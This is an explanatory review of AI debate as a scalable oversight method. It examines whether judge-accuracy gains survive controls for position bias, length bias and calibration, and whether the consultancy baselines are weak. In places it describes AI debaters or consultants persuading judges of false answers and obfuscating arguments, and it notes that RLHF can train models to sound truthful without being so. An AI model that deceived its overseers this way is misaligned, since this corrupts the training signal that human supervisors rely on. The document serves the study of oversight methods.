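# Do reported accuracy gains from AI debate survive controls for judge bias?

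## Debate, consultancy and the accuracy gains to be checked

AI debate is a proposed way of supervising AI systems that have more knowledge than their supervisors. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, reads the exchange and picks an answer. Researchers have tested debate on questions whose answers they already know. Several groups report that judges are right more often after a debate than after hearing a single adviser, and some also report that judges do better after a debate than with no help. But judges have biases that have little to do with the arguments, such as preferring the longer speech or the answer in a certain position, and a weak comparison can make any method look good. It is less clear how much of the reported gain remains in experiments that control for these problems.

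Judge accuracy matters because of how developers train AI systems. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common method, people rate a model's outputs and training pushes the model towards whatever earns high ratings. This works as long as the raters can tell true answers from false ones. When they cannot, RLHF trains models to sound truthful whether or not they are, as *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out. Research on scalable oversight looks for methods that still work in that situation, and debate is one candidate. Under debate, the judge's verdict becomes the training signal, so every wrong verdict rewards a system for arguing successfully for something false. Accuracy experiments estimate how often that would happen.

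### The debate proposal

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes debate as a zero-sum game between two agents. Both see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and a human decides which agent gave the most true and useful information.

In their example, Alice and Bob debate where someone should go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to consider everything about Alaska and Bali, because the debaters follow a single line of argument, each looking for the other's weakest point, until they reach a statement simple enough to check.

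The theoretical case for debate comes from complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems need. The argument models the human judge as a procedure H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. If H answers a question q alone, it can settle the problems in the class P. If one agent supplies a statement x for H to check, H can settle problems of the form ∃x H(q, x), "there is an x that H accepts", which make up the class NP. If an opponent can then reply with y, the first agent wins only if ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), meaning that some statement x survives every possible reply. Each further exchange extends this alternation of ∃ and ∀. When the number of exchanges may grow polynomially with the question's length, perfect play settles every problem in PSPACE, the very large class of problems that a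 computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

Irving and colleagues present this only as an analogy. It assumes perfect play and a judge who gets the last, simple step right. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, noted that it also assumes the honest debater can simulate an exponential number of computing steps, and designed protocols in which a polynomial number is enough. According to *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Barnes and Christiano had already identified the problem of obfuscated arguments, where a dishonest debater builds an argument so long and complicated that the honest one has no concise rebuttal.

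With human judges and actual models, the case for debate depends on the central claim of Irving and colleagues that in a debate it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie". They say that whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical question. In their own small test, a classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit identified 59.4% of the digits correctly, and 88.9% when two agents competing to convince it revealed the pixels. Testing debates in ordinary language required better language models, or human debaters in their place.

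### One question, judged four ways

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) includes some of the transcripts from its experiments. One concerns a science-fiction story in which a woman, Matilda, searches the town of Cedar Falls for a man called Haron Gorka. The question is why nobody in town knows who Gorka is. Answer A, which is correct, is that he is a visitor from another star. Answer B is that he is staying in town under a false name.

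In naive judging, the judge sees only the question and the two answers. Both answers sound plausible for this kind of story, so the judge more or less guesses.

In assigned consultancy, the judge has one adviser, the consultant, who has the full text of the story. The experimenter assigns the consultant answer A to defend half the time and answer B the other half, without telling the judge which. The judge reads the consultant's speeches and can ask questions. The speeches may include quotations, and software marks those that match the story word for word. In the session that Khan and colleagues printed, the consultant had answer B. It quoted a post-office worker who had never heard of Gorka, and added that the police had not either. The judge sensibly asked whether a visitor from space might use an alias and whether Gorka might simply be a recluse. Each time, the consultant repeated that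 the townspeople did not know of Gorka. The judge chose B with 55% confidence. But a character in the story speaks of "visiting every habitable star system from our home near Canopus", a line that a consultant defending B had a strong incentive to leave out.

A debate adds a second expert, who also has the story and defends A. In each round the two write at the same time, having seen each other's speeches from earlier rounds, and the judge reads both. The debater for A can now quote the line about Canopus, and the debater for B has to explain it away. Debate is supposed to help the judge only through this exchange, which depends on the debater with the correct answer finding the line that supports it.

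That does not always happen. In another story from the same experiments, two characters tell each other why they have come to Earth. Paul is there to research humanoid meat, and the other character to scout for thrill-seeking tourists. The question was what Paul was doing in Tangier, and the debater for the wrong answer attributed the other character's words to him. Both debaters' quotations passed the software check, which confirms that the words occur in the story but not who speaks them. Shortly afterwards, Paul frowns and worries about spoiling good meat, which would have shown that he was the meat researcher. The debater for the right answer never quoted that passage, and the judge chose the answer about tourists.

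In the last arrangement, the judge gets the full text and no experts. The judge's accuracy here is roughly the best one can hope for from a judge of that ability, while accuracy in naive judging shows what the judge can do unaided. An accuracy figure for debate is most informative when reported alongside both of these accuracies.

Michael and colleagues introduced assigned consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, in which an expert is dishonest half of the time and the judge cannot tell when. The even split also makes consultancy comparable to debate, where one of the two answers is always right and the judge starts with no reason to favour either. They acknowledge that a model trained with RLHF may be right more than half of the time, which matters a good deal when assessing how much it means for debate to beat consultancy.

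### Hidden texts and visible problems

The stories about Gorka and Paul come from *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a reading-comprehension dataset of 6,737 multiple-choice questions on English texts that average about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The writers had to read a text in full before writing questions about it. Two groups of annotators then tried each question. One had unlimited time, and the other had 40 seconds with the text, enough to skim or search for a keyword, and five more seconds to answer. The questions that most of the hurried group got wrong form the HARD subset, about half of the dataset. In a check with new readers who had unlimited time, majority votes of three matched the official answer on 93.5% of all questions and 89.1% of the hard ones, so most of the questions can be answered by reading the text.

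Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues both used hard questions about science-fiction stories, mostly from the 1950s to the 1970s, that judges are unlikely to know. In the human debates that Michael and colleagues ran, judges began with a credence between 45% and 55% in nine cases out of ten. The stories are also long enough that debaters can reveal only a small part of the text. Even so, two 2022 experiments with short human debates on QuALITY questions failed to raise judge accuracy significantly, as Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) recount in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*.

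Each QuALITY question has four options, and debate experiments keep two of them. Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues paired the correct answer with the wrong one that annotators had chosen as the best distractor. Kenton and colleagues generally paired it with a random wrong answer, which is presumably harder to defend. With two options, a judge who guesses is right 50% of the time instead of 25%, and exactly one debater defends the truth. In the original debate game, the agents choose their own answers and may even agree, so neither condition is guaranteed.

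QuALITY provides a hidden-text task, in which the experts can read a text that the judge cannot. In a visible-problem task, such as a mathematics question or a logic puzzle, the judge sees everything the experts see and differs from them only in ability. Judges who cannot see the text start near chance, so almost any honest quotation from it helps them. When judges can see the problem, they can also try to solve it themselves, and debate is useful only if it improves on that attempt. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, observe that the advantage of debate over consultancy on QuALITY weakens when the judge can see the passage, which suggests that some of the gain comes from fetching evidence rather than from better checking of arguments. The visible-problem task is also closer to the long-run worry, because Kenton and colleagues expect superhuman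 systems to surpass people in reasoning and creativity as well as in access to information.

### Three claims

The published results come down to three claims.

1. Debate beats assigned consultancy. Khan and colleagues report that model judges were right 76% of the time after debate and 54% after consultancy.
2. Debate beats naive judging. The human judges of Khan and colleagues reached 88% with debate, against 60% for people who saw only the question and the answers.
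3. More persuasive debaters make judges more accurate. This claim has no single headline number. Khan and colleagues ranked debaters by how often a judge sided with them, whichever answer they were defending, and found a strong correlation between a debater's rank and the judge's accuracy. With consultants, more persuasion meant lower accuracy.

The first claim has the widest support. Kenton and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy on every task they tried, and in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) human judges reached 70.1% accuracy with debate and 60.0% with consultancy. Michael and colleagues, however, saw no difference between the two when GPT-4 did the arguing. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) still concludes from this literature that debate beats consultancy, provided the consultant is assigned the wrong answer half of the time.

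The evidence for the second claim is weaker. Kenton and colleagues confirmed it for hidden-text tasks but got mixed results for the rest. As of late 2026, results also differ by type of judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) found that people went from 41.3% correct before a debate to 57.6% after it, while weaker models in most settings made no comparable gains and sometimes got worse. On the third claim, Kenton and colleagues found that stronger debaters also help, but by less.

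### Five controls

All of these figures could have arisen because something other than the arguments led the judge to the right answer, or because debate was compared with a weak baseline. Five controls address these possibilities.

- A judge who tends to pick whichever answer comes first will look accurate if the right answer often comes first, so order swapping has the judge decide every item twice, with the answers exchanged, and averages the results.
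- Averaging leaves in the score the items on which the judge merely followed position, and consistency filtering removes them by keeping only those where the judge chooses the same answer in both orders.
- Length matching holds the number of words equal, between two debaters or between whole transcripts, in case judges reward the longer speech or debate wins by giving them more to read.
- Since a plain accuracy score counts a verdict at 51% confidence the same as one at 99%, debate might gain by tipping hesitant judges over the halfway line, and calibrated probabilities (stated confidences that match how often the judge is right) help to expose this.
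- Fair consultancy baselines swap the consultant who defends a falsehood on command for a stronger rival, to find out whether debate wins only because assigned consultancy is so poor.

The last suspicion, that consultancy is a weak baseline, comes from debate researchers themselves. Kenton and colleagues say it is likely weak because a coin flip decides which answer the consultant defends. Elasky and colleagues say that forcing a consultant to defend an answer it would not endorse can artificially weaken the comparison. *Confirmation bias* (2025) lists alternatives that others have built, including one that lets the consultant pick the answer and one that gives the same judge two consultants.

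The cleanest test would be to judge the transcripts of the earlier experiments again under all five controls. Searches of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no such study. Khan and colleagues found gains from debate, while Kenton and colleagues found weak or null effects. Elasky and colleagues discuss this conflict but do not try to fully reconcile the results, because the protocols, tasks and judges differ too much for a direct comparison.

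The check therefore has to draw on partial evidence from controls in the original experiments, extra analyses in their appendices, replications with other models, and newer experiments with better baselines. A verdict is measured if a study applied the control to the comparison in question and published the result, and an inference if the control comes from a different experiment, with other judges or tasks. For instance, Kenton and colleagues measured how swapping the answer order in their own debates affected their own judges. Applying that result to the judges of Khan and colleagues is an inference, and it is weaker the more the two sets of judges differ.

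## How each control changes an accuracy score

A control can correct an error in an accuracy score, but it can also just reduce noise, drop the harder questions or give the judge a second try. Small worked examples help distinguish these effects and estimate what a control would have done to a published figure. The numbers are invented, except those taken from named studies.

### Order swapping

Suppose a debate judge is right 90% of the time when the correct answer comes first and 62% when it comes second. An experimenter who always puts the correct answer first will report 90%. If a coin flip decides the order for each question, the correct answer comes first about half the time, and the expected score is (90% + 62%) / 2 = 76%. Order swapping, in which the judge sees every question in both orders, also gives 76%.

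Swapping the answer order therefore corrects bias in an experiment with a fixed order, but only reduces noise in a randomised one. In 100 questions, coin flips could easily put the correct answer first 55 times instead of 50, which would raise the expected score to 77.4%. Swapping removes this variation but requires twice as many judgements.

Kenton and colleagues report, from private correspondence, that Khan and colleagues always put the correct answer first when they used a single order. For their main results with model judges, Khan and colleagues used both orders, swapping the positions of the answers in each transcript, because otherwise accuracy "might be artificially inflated". Kenton and colleagues randomised the order from the start. When they added the reverse order, with newly generated debates, mean accuracy did not change significantly and the variance fell slightly, as expected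 from the arithmetic. This null result is not evidence that swapping was unnecessary for Khan and colleagues, because their single-order design always put the correct answer first.

Reporting accuracy separately for the two orders helps. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), which studies models that compare images, gives accuracy in the original order, accuracy in the reverse order, their mean, and their difference, which it uses to measure position bias. For the judge above, the difference is 28 points. But this measure works only if the correct answer is mostly in the same position in the original order. If its position is already mixed, even a heavily biased judge will score about the same in both runs. It is safer to report accuracy separately for each position of the correct answer.

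### How position bias can hide a gain

Readers tend to worry that position bias inflates a result. In a balanced experiment it does the opposite. Suppose a judge goes by position with probability p, and otherwise decides on the arguments and is right with probability c. With balanced orders, going by position is right half of the time, so the score is

p/2 + (1 − p)c.

Suppose debates are harder to follow than consultancies, so the judge relies on position more often. In debate p = 0.3 and c = 0.85, while in consultancy p = 0.1 and c = 0.75. The gap between the protocols depends heavily on how the experimenter handles order.

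| Invented example | Debate | Consultancy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge ignores position | 85% | 75% | 10 points |
| Correct answer always first | 89.5% | 77.5% | 12 points |
| Correct answer always second | 59.5% | 67.5% | −8 points |
| Random order or swapping | 74.5% | 72.5% | 2 points |

Subtracting one half from the formula gives (1 − p)(c − 1/2), so position bias shrinks the judge's distance from chance by the factor 1 − p, and a protocol with more bias loses a larger share of it. This matters for debate because Kenton and colleagues often saw more position bias in debate than in their other protocols. A small gap after swapping could mean that debate adds little, or that it adds a fair amount but position bias cancels part of the gain.

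If a study reports accuracy for each order, readers can calculate p and c. In this simple model, p is the difference between the two accuracies, which for debate is 89.5% − 59.5% = 30 points. Dividing the lower accuracy by 1 − p gives c, here 0.595 / 0.7 = 0.85.

Real judges probably don't switch between following position and following arguments. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OSCAR*, a method for ranking AI models from judges' comparisons of their responses, treat the bias as a constant push. They work with log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of one choice divided by the probability of the other. If one response is better than the other by x, the judge's log-odds of choosing it are γx + β when it comes first and γx − β when it comes second. Here γ is the judge's sensitivity to quality and β is the pull of the first position. Averaged over both orders, the probability of choosing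 the better response is

m(x) = ½[σ(γx + β) + σ(γx − β)],

where σ turns log-odds back into a probability. When the responses are equally good, x is zero and m is exactly one half, so averaging has removed the lean. The loss of sensitivity remains. Near x = 0, the averaged log-odds rise with quality at the rate γ(1 − D²), where D is the judge's chance of choosing the first of two equal responses minus the chance of choosing the second. For a judge who picks the first of two equal responses 90% of the time, D is 0.8 and only about 36% of the sensitivity is left.

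If a judge would get a question right 73% of the time without bias, that 90% lean raises its accuracy to 96% when the correct answer comes first and lowers it to 23% when it comes second, for an average of 60%. The loss is smaller on questions where one side is clearly better, because even a strong lean seldom changes the verdict.

Liu and colleagues tested the prediction on 15 model judges, estimating position effects on one set of prompts and sensitivity on another. The observed shrinkage closely matched 1 − D², with a correlation of 0.99 between the logarithms of the two. The judges compared ordinary responses, so applying the formula to debate is an inference, though there is no obvious reason it wouldn't hold for a debate judge with a constant lean.

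### One decision from two readings

An experimenter who has tested the judge with the answers in both orders can also average the two probabilities and take a single verdict. Suppose the judge gives the correct answer a probability of 95% when it comes first and 40% when it comes second. Scoring each order separately gives one right verdict and one wrong one, so the question counts as half correct. Averaging the probabilities first gives 67.5%, so the question counts as fully correct.

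Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AnyJev Technical Report*, average the logarithms of the probabilities instead. Their system reads a language model's choice among fixed options from its next-token probabilities. If position adds a constant β to the log-odds in one order and subtracts it in the other, this average cancels the effect exactly, whereas averaging plain probabilities does not. In the example, the log-odds are 2.94 and −0.41, their mean is 1.27, and the combined probability is 78% instead of 67.5%. With only two answers, both methods always produce the same verdict, because each favours the correct answer exactly when that answer's probability in one order exceeds the wrong answer's probability in the other. The choice of method in a two-answer debate therefore changes the judge's stated confidence but not its accuracy.

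Combining the judge's readings of both orders into one verdict can restore a gain that position bias had hidden. But the second reading can also raise accuracy when there is no bias to remove. On a two-option task, Zhang and colleagues found that combining both orders cut the share of verdicts that changed with the order from 18% to zero. This result was guaranteed, because reversing the order produces the same pair of readings. Mean accuracy rose from 72.0% to 73.3%, but of the seven models whose accuracy changed, only three improved.

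A fair test of the bias correction holds the number of readings constant. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) did this for model judges that choose a score from a rubric, comparing ten readings in balanced orders with ten in one fixed order. Balancing the order detectably improved agreement with human ratings in 8 of 12 comparisons, mostly for the judges with the strongest bias. The other four comparisons were inconclusive.

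Extra votes may not help every protocol equally. When Khan and colleagues took a majority over several verdicts from a GPT-4-Turbo judge, debate accuracy rose by 4 points, while consultancy accuracy fell by up to half a point. This is probably because voting makes the judge's more likely verdict on a question even more likely, whether it is right or wrong. A majority of three independent votes is right 90% of the time if each vote is right with probability 0.8, but only 35% of the time if each is right with probability 0.4. A consultant who argues well for a falsehood creates many questions that the judge usually gets wrong, and voting makes those errors more likely.

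An experimenter who combines readings for debate has to do the same for consultancy and naive judging, or part of the reported gain will come from the voting. Correlated errors also reduce the benefit of voting. If errors have an average correlation of ρ, n votes carry about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a correlation of 0.21 among ten model judges, which makes them worth about 3.5 independent judges. The errors in two readings by one judge are presumably more correlated.

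### Consistency filtering

Each question that consistency filtering drops contributes exactly one half to the swapped score, because the judge is right in one order and wrong in the other. Let a be the accuracy over all questions, s the share of consistent questions and k the accuracy on those. Then a = sk + (1 − s)/2, which gives

k = (a − (1 − s)/2) / s.

If accuracy is 76% and 80% of the questions are consistent, the filtered score is (0.76 − 0.10) / 0.8 = 82.5%. This is 6.5 points higher, although no verdict has changed.

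The higher, filtered score is sometimes the better one. If the judge follows position on a random set of questions and gives the same verdict in both orders on the rest, filtering removes exactly the effect of position bias. In the table above, filtering would raise debate from 74.5% back to 85% and consultancy from 72.5% back to 75%, restoring the full 10-point gap.

But the questions kept by filtering are unlikely to be a random sample. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) had six models compare school texts and student essays in both orders, and sorted the pairs by how far apart human raters had placed them. On the school texts, GPT-5.4-mini gave the same verdict in both orders for 66% of the closest quarter of pairs and 96% of the most distant quarter. Filtering therefore tends to keep the easier questions, and a judge's score of 82.5% on them is a poor guide to its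 accuracy on the rest. Brocai and Becker expect close pairs to be rarer on tasks with objectively checkable answers and candidates of clearly different quality, but debate experiments that deliberately choose the most tempting wrong answer probably produce closer pairs.

Filtering also inflates the accuracy score of a judge that is inconsistent but has no position bias. Suppose such a judge has an 80% chance of being right on every question, independently at each reading. Its two answers will differ on 32% of questions, and it will be right on 94% of the rest. Repeating a question in the same order can separate position bias from randomness. *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026), an audit of models that evaluate image edits, found one judge that reversed 60.9% of its verdicts when the order changed and 10.5% when nothing changed. In the paper's words, keeping only the agreeing verdicts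 "filters rather than resolves" the instability.

Filtering causes the biggest problem when comparing protocols. Suppose debate scores 74% with 60% of questions consistent, and consultancy scores 78% with 90% consistent. After filtering, debate scores 90% and consultancy 81%. Debate now looks 9 points better, although it was 4 points worse on the full set. The filtered scores cover different sets of questions, because the filter removed 40% of the questions for debate but only 10% for consultancy.

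A study can fix this by scoring both protocols only on the questions where the judge is consistent under both, but the result then applies only to those questions, which are likely to be easy. The study should at least report how many questions it kept. *Rehearse* (2026), which tests whether model judges can predict which of two proposed modifications will work, has its judges abstain when the order changes their verdict. It reports the share of pairs that receive a verdict as coverage and the accuracy on those pairs as selective accuracy. Readers can use these two figures to calculate accuracy over all questions. For example, if selective accuracy is 90% and coverage is 60%, overall accuracy is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 74%, counting abstentions as 50% accurate.

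### Length matching

A judge may favour whichever debater writes more. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) measures this length bias as accuracy when the correct answer is the longer one, minus accuracy when it is the shorter one. Suppose these accuracies are 85% and 65%. If the correct debater writes more in half of the debates, the judge scores 75%. If the correct debater writes more in 70% of them, the judge scores 79%, and the extra 4 points come from length. If the incorrect debater writes more in most debates, the bias lowers the score instead.

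Controlling for length assumes that length carries no information. A debater arguing for the correct answer may write more because there is more evidence to quote, and shortening that speech would remove evidence the judge should use. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tests whether judges prefer length itself or the content that comes with it, using two kinds of response pair. In one, the longer response adds elaboration but no new facts. In the other, the longer response is complete and the shorter one lacks part of the content. A judge that favours length will prefer the longer response in both cases, while a judge that attends to content has a reason to do so only in the second. Three of the models in that study preferred padding to some degree but also nearly always recognised the complete response.

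*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) draws a similar distinction between a response's desirability, which does not depend on length, and its "information mass", which does. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) summarizes that paper as attributing the success of longer responses mainly to information mass. If the same is true of debate speeches, accuracy could drop after length matching partly because the matching removed evidence, so the drop would not show that the earlier score was spurious.

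A debate has twice as much expert text as a consultancy if every expert writes the same amount. Khan and colleagues corrected for this by allowing debaters 150 words per speech and consultants 300, so that both protocols have at most 900 words of expert argument over three rounds. They introduced the doubled allowance during their trials with human judges, to rule out the possibility that debate wins because its transcripts are longer. Kenton and colleagues asked for at most 150 words per turn in both roles, which over three rounds allows 900 words of argument in a debate but only 450 in a consultancy. Some of debate's advantage over consultancy in their experiments may therefore come from the additional text, especially on hidden-text tasks, where more words leave room for more quotations.

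No word limit can give a debate and a consultancy both the same total length and the same number of words per answer. Under the rules of Khan and colleagues, all 900 words of a consultancy support one answer, while each answer in a debate gets 450. The consultant argues for a false answer half of the time, so doubling the consultant's allowance could raise or lower the judge's accuracy. The two debaters' speeches can also differ in length. Khan and colleagues generally accepted speeches of 70 to 150 words, so one debater could still write twice as much as the other.

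### Calibrated probabilities

Suppose that on 20 questions out of 100, the judge gives the correct answer a probability of 49% after a consultancy and 51% after a debate, with no difference on the rest. Accuracy rises by 20 points, although the judge has learned almost nothing from the debate.

The Brier score has no such cutoff. It is the average, over all questions, of the squared difference between 1 and the probability the judge gave to the correct answer. A judge who is always certain and right scores 0, one who is always certain and wrong scores 1, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. On the 20 questions above, the score improves only from 0.26 to 0.24.

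A lower Brier score can reflect better calibration or more correct answers. A judge who always reports 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.24. A judge who always reports 90% and is right 90% of the time is no better calibrated, but scores 0.09. Khan and colleagues take their human judges' lower Brier scores in debate as a sign of better calibration. Those judges were also right more often in debate, so supporting that inference requires the paper's separate plots of confidence against accuracy.

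Recalibrating an overconfident judge usually can't change the accuracy comparison. The most common method is temperature scaling, which *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) recommended as simple and often the most effective. It multiplies all of the judge's log-odds by the same positive number, chosen to fit a set of questions with known answers. With a multiplier of one half, a confidence of 95% becomes 81% and one of 60% becomes 55%. No confidence crosses 50%, so every verdict stays the same. (Changing the temperature at which a model samples its text is a different operation, and may well change verdicts.) *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) proved that temperature scaling is the only linear rescaling that never changes a verdict. An accuracy gain will therefore remain after temperature scaling whether or not judge bias produced it.

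Correcting a constant lean can change a judge's verdicts. Suppose a judge gives the consultant's answer 70% on average, although consultants are right only half of the time. The correction divides the probability of the consultant's answer by 0.7 and that of the other answer by 0.3, then rescales the results to sum to one. If the judge gave the consultant's answer 60% on a particular question, the correction lowers that to 39% and flips the verdict. Zhang and colleagues use a partial version of this correction, estimating the average from questions without known answers. They warn that it lowers accuracy when one label is correct much more often than the other. This isn't a problem in assigned consultancy, because the experimenter makes the consultant's answer right and wrong equally often.

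*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* fine-tuned its judge on human verdicts. The untrained GPT-4-Turbo judge had agreed with the consultant 72% of the time, and the fine-tuning was meant to bring that rate closer to 50%. Fine-tuning can change how well a judge evaluates arguments as well as how strongly it favors the consultant, so the resulting accuracy combines both effects.

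With probabilities, one can also measure how accurate a judge is when confident. To draw an accuracy-coverage curve, one ranks the verdicts by confidence, drops the least confident ones step by step, and plots accuracy on the rest against the share kept. When Khan and colleagues dropped human verdicts below 75% confidence in debates without judge interaction, they kept 65% of the questions, and the judges were right on 94% of those. Overall accuracy was 88%, so the judges were right on roughly 77% of the dropped questions. Temperature scaling does not change the curve because it preserves the ranking. One can also use the curves to compare two protocols at the same coverage, which consistency filtering does not allow, though the remaining questions may still differ between the protocols.

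### The score for assigned consultancy

In assigned consultancy the judge is right by believing a correct consultant or by disbelieving an incorrect one, and the score is the average of the two rates:

score = ½ × (share of correct consultants believed + share of incorrect consultants disbelieved).

A judge who always agrees with the consultant believes 100% of correct consultants and disbelieves 0% of incorrect ones, so the judge's accuracy is (100% + 0%) / 2 = 50%. A judge who never agrees also scores 50%. A judge who believes 90% of correct consultants but disbelieves only 18% of incorrect ones scores 54%, barely above chance.

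Averaging the two rates matters when the data contain unequal numbers of correct and incorrect consultants. If this judge happened to get 60 correct consultants and 40 incorrect ones, the plain share of right verdicts would be 61%. Khan and colleagues assigned answers at random for each human judgement, which left some judges with more correct consultants than others, so they averaged the two rates for each judge to remove this effect. Balancing the order of the answers in a debate serves the same purpose.

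Judges who behave quite differently can also get the same score of 54%. A judge who believes 54% of correct consultants and disbelieves 54% of incorrect ones gets it without any lean towards agreement. For the judge with 90% and 18%, the lean is part of the reason the score is low. If the lean adds a constant to the judge's log-odds, as position does in the model of Liu and colleagues, removing it would raise the score from 54% to about 58%. Ensembled consultancy tries to do something similar by comparing two consultancies on the same question, where a constant lean raises both consultancies' scores equally.

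The judge's tendency to agree with the consultant lowers accuracy this much only because the consultant is wrong half of the time. If consultants were right 90% of the time, and the same judge believed right and wrong consultants at the same rates as before, 83% of the verdicts would be correct. A judge who always agreed would be correct 90% of the time.

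## Measurements of bias in judges of debates

How much these corrections matter depends on how biased the judges of debates are. Khan and colleagues found that their model judges favoured longer speeches, favoured answers in certain positions, were too confident, and sometimes believed quotations that the software had marked as unverified, despite instructions not to. The researchers rewrote the instructions to deal with the unverified quotations and ran separate tests of the other three biases. Other groups have since measured the advantage of speaking last, the effect of speech length on small models, and the influence of rhetorical tricks on people.

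### Exchanging the answers in a finished debate

To measure position bias, Khan and colleagues showed each judge the same speeches twice, with the labels A and B swapped between the answers. They didn't need to rerun the debate because the debaters' instructions never mentioned these letters or the opponent's name, so the speeches didn't either. Debater A always came first in the transcript, so the swap changed both an answer's letter and when the judge read its defence. A judge who shifts towards A may therefore be favouring the letter or whichever side comes first.

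In every protocol, accuracy on a set of 47 questions shifted most for GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older and weaker OpenAI model. GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy shifted about as little as people's did, except in naive judging, where people's shifted more, presumably because they had little other information to judge by. With so few questions, only large shifts are strong evidence of position bias. If a judge with no position bias changed its verdict at random on nine of the 47 questions, its two accuracies would typically differ by about three questions, or 6 percentage points.

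The most extreme case was GPT-4-Base, which is GPT-4 before it was trained as a chat assistant. Khan and colleagues wanted to use its probabilities, which they expected to be better calibrated, but the model always chose answer A. Such a judge scores 100% if the correct answer always comes first, 0% if it always comes second, and 50% averaged over both orders, whatever the debaters write.

The researchers expected GPT-4-Turbo's confidence to be near 50% on questions where swapping the answers reversed its verdict. Its average confidence was lower on these questions, but in 25% of cases it reversed its verdict and remained more than 98% confident. This could mean a quarter of the reversed verdicts or a quarter of all cases. GPT-4-Turbo's 76% accuracy in debate is consistent with either reading, since reversals in a quarter of all cases would only limit accuracy over both orders to 87.5% (each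 reversed question counts as half correct). A quarter of the reversed verdicts seems more likely, because the paper describes this judge's position bias as similar to the minimal bias of people.

On both readings, dropping low-confidence verdicts leaves some position bias. The finding fits poorly with the model in *OSCAR*, where position adds a constant to the judge's log-odds. To move a judge from 98% confidence in one answer to 98% confidence in the other, that constant has to be at least 3.9, which would be enough to reverse every verdict that the arguments alone support with less than 98% confidence. More likely, the effect of position varies from question to question, in which case a correction based on the average effect will be too strong for some questions and too weak for others.

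To test for overconfidence, Khan and colleagues collected GPT-4-Turbo's probabilities on the transcripts that their human judges had read. The model was overconfident in every protocol, whereas the human judges were underconfident in debate. The model was better calibrated on debates in which a human judge had asked questions, but the researchers suspect that it picked up clues from the judge's messages.

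The judge model's accuracy was higher in debate than in consultancy at every level of coverage on its accuracy-coverage curves. Temperature scaling does not change these curves, so the kind of uniform overconfidence it corrects cannot explain debate's lead with this judge. In consultancy, the model's accuracy was not high even on its most confident verdicts.

### Fixed and random orders

Khan and colleagues recommend judging every debate in both orders, while Kenton and colleagues conclude from their own null result that randomising the order is enough. By Kenton's account, Khan's single-order setting always put the correct answer first. Adding the reverse order in that setting removes an error that randomising would have prevented, so the two recommendations mostly do not conflict.

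A result from another of Khan's experiments fits that account. When GPT-4-Base rated the persuasiveness of candidate speeches, it consistently gave lower probabilities to the debater with the wrong answer, and Khan and colleagues suspected position bias. A model that always prefers A would produce this pattern if the correct answer was in position A.

Kenton's team had the debaters write a new debate for the reverse order, so a verdict could also change because of a better quotation or a weaker rebuttal. Mean accuracy can still be compared, but it is impossible to tell which verdicts were due to position. Filtering such pairs for consistency would also drop questions on which the verdict changed only because the debaters argued differently the second time.

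If there are plenty of questions, randomising the order gives a more precise estimate of accuracy than swapping does for the same number of verdicts. The judge in the earlier filtering example is right 76% of the time and consistent on 80% of questions. Judging 100 questions once each, in a randomly chosen order, gives a standard error of 4.3 points. Judging the same 100 questions in both orders lowers it to 3.6 points, while judging 200 different questions once each lowers it to 3.0. Swapping is worth the extra verdicts when questions are scarce or when the aim is to measure the bias itself.

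Kenton and colleagues measured position bias by averaging the position of the judge's chosen answer, counting the first as 1 and the second as 2. The correct answer came first as often as second, so an unbiased judge averages 1.5. If the average is m, the judge's accuracy when the correct answer is first minus its accuracy when the correct answer is second equals 3 − 2m. An average of 1.4 therefore means a gap of 20 percentage points. If the judge sometimes picks the first answer because of its position and otherwise follows the arguments, this average also means that position bias has reduced the judge's margin above chance accuracy by a fifth.

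Their judges showed more position bias in debate than in the other protocols, so the bias makes debate's measured lead too small. Applying this to Khan's results is an inference, and it doesn't hold for every comparison. Khan's human judges, for example, showed the most position bias in naive judging. If position decided a tenth of their naive verdicts, removing that bias would raise the naive score from 60% to about 61% and slightly shrink debate's lead over it.

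The purpose of the accuracy figure also matters. A developer who trains models on a judge's verdicts is training on biased verdicts, and will get the lead that debate would have without position bias only by finding a way to remove that bias.

### The advantage of speaking second

In both groups' main experiments, the debaters wrote their speeches simultaneously. In a sequential debate, the second speaker sees the first speaker's latest speech before replying, and speaks last. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested whether this gives the second speaker an advantage in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*. They had four models (o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) debate 145 moral dilemmas and other contested questions over three rounds, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge.

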